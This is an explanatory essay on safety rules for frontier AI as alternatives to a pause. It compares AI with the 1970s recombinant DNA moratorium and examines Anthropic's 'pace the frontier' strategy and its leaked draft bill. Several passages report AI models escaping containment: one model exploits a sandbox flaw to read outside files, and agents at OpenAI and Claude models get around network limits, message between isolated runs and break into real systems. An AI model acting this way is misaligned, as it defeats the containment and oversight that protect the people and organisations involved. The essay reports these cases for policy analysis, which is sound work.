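# Safety rules for frontier AI that keep a country's research lead: alternatives to a pause

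## What a pause would stop, and what is proposed instead

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some legislators have called for a pause in making these models more capable, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Others take the same dangers seriously but reject a pause. They want their own country to set up technical standards, safety protocols, testing and licensing while it still has the best models. Opponents of regulation reject both approaches, often because they expect either one to slow research and help a rival, which for American writers usually means China.

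The definition of the frontier is partly a matter of choice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge, defines it by capability, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. Lawmakers and treaty drafters often prefer a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Capability is closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, while developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take before they start.

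### From training to release

Every safety rule and every kind of pause applies to some stage of developing or using a model. The stages below follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though in practice they overlap.

Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers make the resulting base model useful by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. They alternate between training and tests until the model meets their specifications. Finally, they add filters, tools and an interface to turn the model into a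 product. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A company that starts behind can narrow the gap faster and more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, since it needs a stronger model to copy.

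Testing happens alongside all this. A developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes this process at one American company. Anthropic took snapshots of the model during training and ran most of the published tests on the final ones. Its staff did most of this testing, but outside evaluators also examined the model. One of them saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for such tests, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. The model's knowledge runs to June 2026 and the system card came out on September 1, so at most three months separated the newest data from the release, and a rule that added a month would lengthen that gap by at least a third.

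In pre-release testing, government or outside experts test a model before the public can use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing for the American government.

A developer's own staff use a model before the public does, a stage called internal deployment. Outsiders currently know little about this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that it is a key source of both benefits and risks, because the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. For example, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, because of the jump in its capabilities, and gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Meanwhile the model was, in Anthropic's words, "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding and generating data, and the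 company reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites this figure as evidence that developers could feasibly disclose summary figures about their internal work without revealing exactly how they divide their computing power.

A company can release a model in several ways. It can offer the model to everyone through its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, or loosen the safeguards for vetted users only, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A company can also publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall such an open-weight model once copies have spread.

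A rule that applies only when a model is released still lets the developer keep the model in house and use it to build the next one.

### The calls to stop

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

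The six-month pause proposed in the letter would have stopped only the training of more powerful models. Research on existing systems and their sale could have continued. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, while policymakers set up new regulators, liability rules and a way of tracking large pools of computing power. The laboratories carried on training anyway. Much of what opponents of a pause now propose is already in the letter, but they object to stopping training while the rules are written.

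Later calls went further. In November 2023 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft moratorium that drew on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement against superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans. Signatories wanted to prohibit its development until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists an unusual mix of supporters, including the AI pioneer Hinton and Steve Bannon. The statement sets no end date and leaves open which current work counts as developing superintelligence. Any law on the subject would have to settle that question first.

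Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, think that developers are not on track to make artificial superintelligence safe in time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they draft a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid new training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and that ceiling. The ceiling is low enough to rule out new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025 that took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models.

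The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms make a model more capable at the same amount of computation. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, because inspectors can only check chips they can find. The halt would last until researchers had solved the safety problems, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", presumably because every country would be held to the same limit. They accept this because they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

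Most of these plans are weak on how such a halt would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies that expect the limit to lapse would use the time to prepare for rapid development afterwards. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with it and resent the loss of control. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for continuing. The proposal would also allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke also notes that a cap on computation alone would not stop progress, since better data and algorithms would keep raising capabilities.

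Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the idea to Congress in September 2026 with a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Campaigners have also held protests, including a nationwide one in October, covered in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), and a rally in Berlin on November 1 that drew about 90 people, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026).

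A plan can include both a pause and licensing, as the Sanders bill does. Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, called for both the same week in *Statement*. He asked every country to require licensing both before development and before release, and to halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. Licensing also amounts to a pause if the regulator refuses every applicant.

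### Rules short of a halt

The main alternatives differ in how much of the decision they leave to the developer. This section covers them roughly in order from mildest to strictest.

| Rule | Who decides, and at which stage |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer makes every decision about the model, but must publish or report its tests, safeguards and incidents, mostly around release and sometimes during internal use. |
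| Technical standard | A standards body or agency writes an agreed, checkable specification, and the developer must meet it when building, testing or securing the model. |
| Outside audit | An independent assessor judges the developer's safety work, before release or continuously, while the developer keeps the decision to release. |
| Power to block | A government agency can stop a model, usually after testing and before release; if the agency does nothing, the release goes ahead. |
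| Licensing | A government agency must give permission before training, release or operation; until it does, the developer waits. |
| Pacing | Governments, or developers under a common agreement, decide how fast frontier capabilities may grow, and so act on training and on AI's part in research. |

The ranking is rough because a rule's content matters as much as its form. A demanding standard can burden a company more than a licence that officials grant in a week. Most of the stricter rules also include standards, since an auditor or a licensing agency needs something to judge a model against. According to Aguirre's institute, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, called for common model-testing standards at the UN Security Council in September 2026.

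Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how much of their computing power they use for internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They admit that these facts could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors, and that news of a large shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up. They therefore propose that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Several American states have written disclosure laws, but Congress could override them, which is known as preemption.

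The argument for outside audits is that they can catch problems company staff miss. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards. Embedded evaluators, unlike visiting ones, have continuing, employee-like access to the developer, but neither kind can stop a release.

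To block or license models, a government needs an agency that can judge them, and few governments have one ready. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had institutions but were weaker on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

Pacing means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. One tool is a compute floor, which requires a developer to devote a minimum share of its computing power to a stated use such as safety research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. The signatories left open when to use them. That September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible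 pacing" in the same week that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

### What it means to lead

Replying to the 2023 letter, Richards (2023), then a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called for "American leadership" in place of a pause. Leadership can mean at least four things: having the best model, the most computing power, the most researchers or the most widely used products. A country can have some of these without the others. Richards quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on the prospect of a technology "imbued with Chinese values", which is a worry about whose products people use.

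From here on, "leadership" mostly means having the best model, and "research lead" means how many months one country's best models are ahead of a rival's. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, so the best Chinese models do roughly what the best American ones did seven months earlier.

How much a rule seems to harm a country's lead depends on what "lead" means. If an agency keeps a model from the public, the developer loses customers, and its country may lose influence abroad. But the best model still exists, and the company can still do research with it. Secrecy may even protect the lead for a while, because rivals cannot distil a model whose outputs they never see. A cap on training, by contrast, directly limits the best model, while leaving chips and researchers where they are.

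A safety rule that slows a country's developers may end its research lead, and a country that loses the lead may also lose the power to make rules. Richards made an early version of this argument in April 2023, saying that undemocratic rivals would ignore a pause and use it to get ahead. Most advocates of a halt answer that it must bind those rivals too. Scher and colleagues agree that stopping alone would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of a seven-month lead. A one-month review before release would shorten the lead by at most one month, and by less if the developer keeps training its next model during the review.

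## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1980: a pause that became a safety standard

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They insert it into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some of these experiments because they feared creating new diseases. Most of the work went ahead from February 1975 under provisional safeguards. The American government issued detailed rules in 1976 and loosened them over the next several years.

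### The halt and its way out

Worry about recombinant DNA began when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to splice genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, feared that the virus's tumour genes would get into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, which also lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule this out and postponed the experiment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put a new gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, which copied and used it. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

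A committee under Berg replied with the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria. The committee asked only for care in work with ordinary animal DNA. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that science might lose some worthwhile experiments.

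The signatories wanted the halt to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the new molecules from spreading. That condition was vague, but they also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which forced a decision. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines.

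Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's history, everyone observed the halt. It lasted about seven months, close to the six months requested of AI laboratories in the 2023 letter.

The promised meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, 60 of them from outside the United States. According to *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020), lawyers warned them that federal agencies would take over if they could not agree on how to regulate themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the participants voted on it piece by piece on the last morning. Most work could go ahead with safeguards, but a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous germs or toxin genes, still had to wait.

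### Matching the containment to the risk

The core of the agreement was to match precautions to risk. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and set precautions for each. They admitted that the first risk estimates would be partly guesswork, so they wanted protection to start high and change with the evidence.

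NIH took sixteen months to turn the Asilomar statement into stricter, more detailed guidelines. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment relied on organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 meant the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12. EK2 meant a system weakened so that no more than about one in 100 million organisms carrying the new DNA would survive outside. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

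Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed a level of each kind, so that one barrier could hold if the other failed. These were the levels for some experiments with unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA, which might contain unknown harmful genes:

| Source of the DNA | Physical and biological containment |
|---|---|
| Low-hazard bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
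| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

Researchers who purified a piece of bird DNA to 99 per cent and showed that it carried no harmful genes could drop one level on either scale. The primate rule was close to a ban at first, because nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval and few P4 laboratories existed. NIH also postponed six classes of experiment, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

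NIH enforced the rules through its existing grant system. Scientists applying for money had to estimate the hazard of their experiments and state what containment they would use. A biohazard committee at the scientist's institution certified the equipment and facilities, and the NIH panels that already judged the science also checked the safety plan. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for their own grants. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but most chose to.

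### Why the rules loosened

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how NIH loosened its rules. By 1978 NIH had found them needlessly strict, and that December it issued a looser version with a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 it eased some of the requirements for the K-12 strain, which about 80 per cent of all studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the whole system voluntary, and the NIH committee discussed their proposal in April 1981. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

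Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) attributed the loosening to evidence. *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a chapter of its 1984 study of the industry, reported that formal studies had lowered the estimates of risk and that nobody had found any harm to people or the environment. The historian Susan Wright, whose work Huzair draws on, puts more weight on money. Investors arrived after 1977, and scientists and companies then pushed together for a reversal. The two accounts are compatible, since the evidence gave regulators less reason to resist that pressure.

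Opponents of regulation can fairly say that biologists gave up useful work over dangers that mostly did not exist. A National Academies report later judged many of the feared laboratory risks "greatly overestimated or simply nonexistent". This finding also weakens a common argument for the rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI policy, cites the decades of research after Asilomar without a documented public health incident. If the hazards were small, that record would probably have been clean without any rules. The episode is better evidence of how much such rules hold back research, and the National Library of Medicine's history concludes that the halt slowed progress only briefly.

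### What happened to the American lead

Genentech, the first company founded to exploit recombinant DNA, started in 1976, the same year as the guidelines. In 1977 researchers got bacteria to use the gene for the hormone somatostatin. When Genentech first sold shares to the public in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 in twenty minutes. By the end of 1981 there were more than 80 new biotechnology firms, and in 1982 American and British regulators approved human insulin made with the technique. In 1984 the United States led the world in the science and its commercial use.

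The safety rules do not explain this success. Safety regulation was only one of ten factors that OTA listed as possibly deciding which country led, along with others such as finance, research funding, trained staff and patents. The rules did not prevent the success either, even though they were strictest when the first companies formed. By 1984, after the loosening, the United States had the lightest research rules of the six countries OTA compared, and Japan had the heaviest. Japanese researchers needed government permission to work with more than 20 litres of culture, and only six companies had obtained it.

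Drug approval was a bigger handicap. OTA ranked the United States behind every competitor except Japan on the time and cost of drug approval. American law also banned the export of unapproved drugs, and Genentech argued that this would force it to hand its production methods to foreign partners. So the approval rules for finished products did more to push technology abroad than the safety standard for laboratory work. In another National Academies report, industry leaders called the American lead fragile and warned that burdensome rules would delay products. But Eisner's *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology* says that a later OTA study still called the country the front-runner.

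### Britain's version

British officials, by contrast, saw the new biology mainly as a question of workplace safety, because in 1973 a laboratory technician in London had caught smallpox and infected two hospital visitors, who died. They could build on an existing law, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which covered universities.

A working party under Robert Williams proposed four levels of containment in August 1976, but wanted experts to judge each experiment individually. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group began doing so that December. Its members included eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists and four people representing the public. Singer found the British and American rules broadly similar, though Britain banned no experiment outright. Britain's rules also covered all research, including work in companies.

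For a while the American and British systems competed. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that the European Science Foundation recommended the British one in 1976, while a European molecular biology body left each country to choose. Most countries had followed the American lead in writing their rules. When the Americans began to loosen theirs, British industry demanded equal treatment, and by March 1979 the British group had moved its risk categories very close to NIH's. A leading country that sets a standard can spread caution abroad, but its rivals will find it hard to stay stricter once it relaxes its own rules.

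### How far the comparison with AI holds

Writers on AI risk have drawn on this case for years. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites earlier research that found similar worries in both fields, such as the newness of the risks and the difficulty of reasoning about them. Agreement also depends on a small group in both cases, since the leading molecular biologists could meet in the chapel of a conference centre and only a handful of companies train frontier models.

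The biggest difference from AI is that NIH could enforce its guidelines because scientists needed its money, whereas frontier developers raise their own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the dominance of private industry among the reasons that nuclear rules transfer poorly to AI, along with the speed of progress and the fact that software is intangible. The same reasons apply to the NIH guidelines. Companies did follow those guidelines voluntarily, and OTA knew of no publicised breach. But members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, with proposals that included licensing and a total moratorium, so companies had reason to show that voluntary rules worked. For AI, control over computing power might replace grants as a means of enforcement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a proposal for the firms that supply computing power to keep records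 and enforce rules.

The containment scale is also hard to copy. Biologists could test whether a weakened strain met the one-in-100-million limit, but AI developers have no equally clear measure of whether a model is safe. Unlike a bacterium, an AI model can also find and exploit flaws in its containment, as the Anthropic model described earlier did with its sandbox. Biologists' estimates of risk could settle because they studied much the same bacteria year after year. Each new frontier model is more capable than the last, so an AI standard might have to tighten over time.

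NIH took sixteen months to write its guidelines, more than twice Finke's estimate of the American lead over China in AI. Research continued during those months because the Asilomar statement served as a provisional standard. AI regulators could likewise issue rough rules first and detailed ones later.

Critics of Asilomar object that wider society had no representatives there. Science for the People, an activist group, sent a letter that the participants circulated but did not discuss. In Wright's account, the organisers reduced the subject to a technical question of containment and silenced scientists who worried about how society would use genetic engineering. This narrow focus probably made agreement possible within four days, but it did not settle the matter. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, describes about five years of angry hearings, town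 meetings and lawsuits afterwards. NIH added 14 members to its committee in December 1978, six of them from outside biology. Britain gave outsiders seats on its own group from the start, but that group worked under the Official Secrets Act until July 1978, and one professor complained about its secrecy.

The scientists also left out weapons. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to ban the use of recombinant DNA for biological warfare, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already banned it. That treaty took effect a month after the Asilomar conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that states made the treaty, while individual scientists organised the conference. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but was secretly running a large biological weapons programme.

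In 1974 this gap did little harm to the agreement among scientists because their main competitors worked in friendly countries. Some European laboratories had also received NIH grants. Britain and West Germany made biotechnology a national priority only in 1980, and Japan and France in 1981. Governments already treat frontier AI as a contest, so an agreement among researchers would do much less to reassure them that a rival had stopped.

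## The argument for writing rules from the front, and Anthropic as its test

The biologists who signed the 1974 letter stopped part of their own work while their field wrote its rules. Anthropic also thinks that people at the front of a field should shape its safety rules, but it rejects stopping. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in two essays, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The argument rests on four claims:

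- People learn how to make AI safe mainly by working with the most capable models.
- Other companies copy a leader's safety practices more readily than a follower's.
- A lead gives a company or a country time to spend on safety.
- If careful developers stop, careless companies or authoritarian governments will set the terms.

The argument involves two leads. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google affects its influence on the industry, and America's lead over China affects what authoritarian governments can do. If Anthropic stopped, America would still have other frontier developers, so the danger from China is a reason for some American company to stay in front, but not necessarily Anthropic.

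### Learning from the newest models

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models could not yet work coherently on their own as agents, and they were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to work on their alignment (making a model's goals match what its developers intend) felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

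He changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026, and because of a serious incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's account of the incident. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, and broke into parts of both companies' systems. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems.

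These incidents support Amodei's claim, since nobody could have observed such behaviour in the models of 2023. But Anthropic searched only after OpenAI's disclosure, so having a frontier model did not ensure that it learned from the model promptly. It also told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked this back. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, includes the letter in a list of nine complaints, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

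The claim is also a better argument for studying frontier models than for building the next one. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and researchers could keep studying them during a pause. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes something similar in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, where a company would stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products. Amodei could reply that the next models will have dangers that today's lack, just as today's have dangers that nobody could study in 2023. That may well be true, but the same reply would justify building every later model too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

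### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of influence the "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff and customers, so competitors feel pressure to match them. When a practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He stresses that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

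The clearest recent example is Amodei's commitment, in his September essay, that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction. But OpenAI may have wanted outside assessors anyway after the summer's incident.

The influence of Anthropic's older practices is harder to trace. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove Anthropic's influence, since all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. A leader can also lower standards. Calvin also complains that Anthropic's latest safety framework dropped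 the company's promises to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that risks were low enough. Rivals that copy Anthropic's strict practices may copy this change as well.

Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for a leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic has grown fast. Dubach puts its valuation after five years at $380 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that it signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Calvin also points to a team designing the company's own chips, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and the finding that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks.

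In a public reply to Calvin, Amodei called these items ordinary business from before his own call to slow down, and listed safety measures that he said had cost the company far more. These included delaying Mythos, blocking biological misuse aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting state laws when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures were costly, but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Neither list settles the matter, which depends on how much Anthropic sped up its competitors as well as how much it improved their conduct. The speedup is especially hard to estimate.

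It is also unclear how far ahead a company must be. In the autumn, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and Calvin included the comment among his complaints. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. In a footnote to his November essay, he says that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind and keep part of its influence.

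### The leaked bill

Anthropic also expected that leading on AI would give it a say in Washington, where it could argue for adequate rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes this as a large part of the company's stated strategy. In June 2026, the company told Congress not to block state AI rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

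On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Congress already had the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both texts would make outside evaluators assess developers for catastrophic risk, and both would override state laws on frontier AI. But Hashim found Anthropic's draft much weaker, for several reasons:

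- Evaluators could certify themselves, without the standards or licensing of the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete on offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm from letting the model go ahead.
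- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than under existing law.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or say what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need a new act of Congress.

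The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Mowshowitz finds it stronger than the Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill. He said the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, such as Amodei's ideas on pacing, which were still too new. He also called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

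Anthropic had some reason to want the courts involved, because the executive branch had targeted the company. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's wish to protect itself. A court hearing is a sensible safeguard against an agency that might block a model for political reasons. But that risk does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the court should have to consider only the harm from blocking a model.

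The episode counts against the claim that a leader will use its influence to get stronger rules. Two legislators had already written a stronger bill, and Anthropic used its access to offer a weaker one. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after a backlash from safety advocates, which Stanciuc (2026) covered in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Six weeks later, in a November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

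### How much time a lead buys

According to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks that if China does not join a slowdown, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Finke estimates this lead at seven months, less than the year or two that Amodei would like. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at one to two years, because America has about ten times as much computing power as China. Finke compares finished models, while Astral Codex Ten compares the resources for making them.

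Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks even two years would be too short. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have America resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

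Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. If one more year of work would be enough, a one-year lead is extremely valuable. If the work takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and only an agreement with China can provide the time. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

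Anthropic's own lead is shorter still. CA23 thinks the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be under a month on current trends. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If CA23 is right, Anthropic could lose its whole lead in six weeks unless its rivals also slow down. Investors seemed unworried, and the share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

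Supporters of a pause were unimpressed by Anthropic's waiting period. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

### If the careful developers stop

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By November he wanted to slow down but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

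For a single company, the more immediate worry is its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while the world became no safer. Irving answers with a conditional pause, in which the company would stop on its own terms, invite others to join, and resume training if nobody did. It would then lose some time but keep its place at the frontier. It would be hard to decide whether the pause was working, though, and Irving notes that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about how others will respond.

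Anthropic's employees face the same choice themselves. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger stayed, although he put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies.

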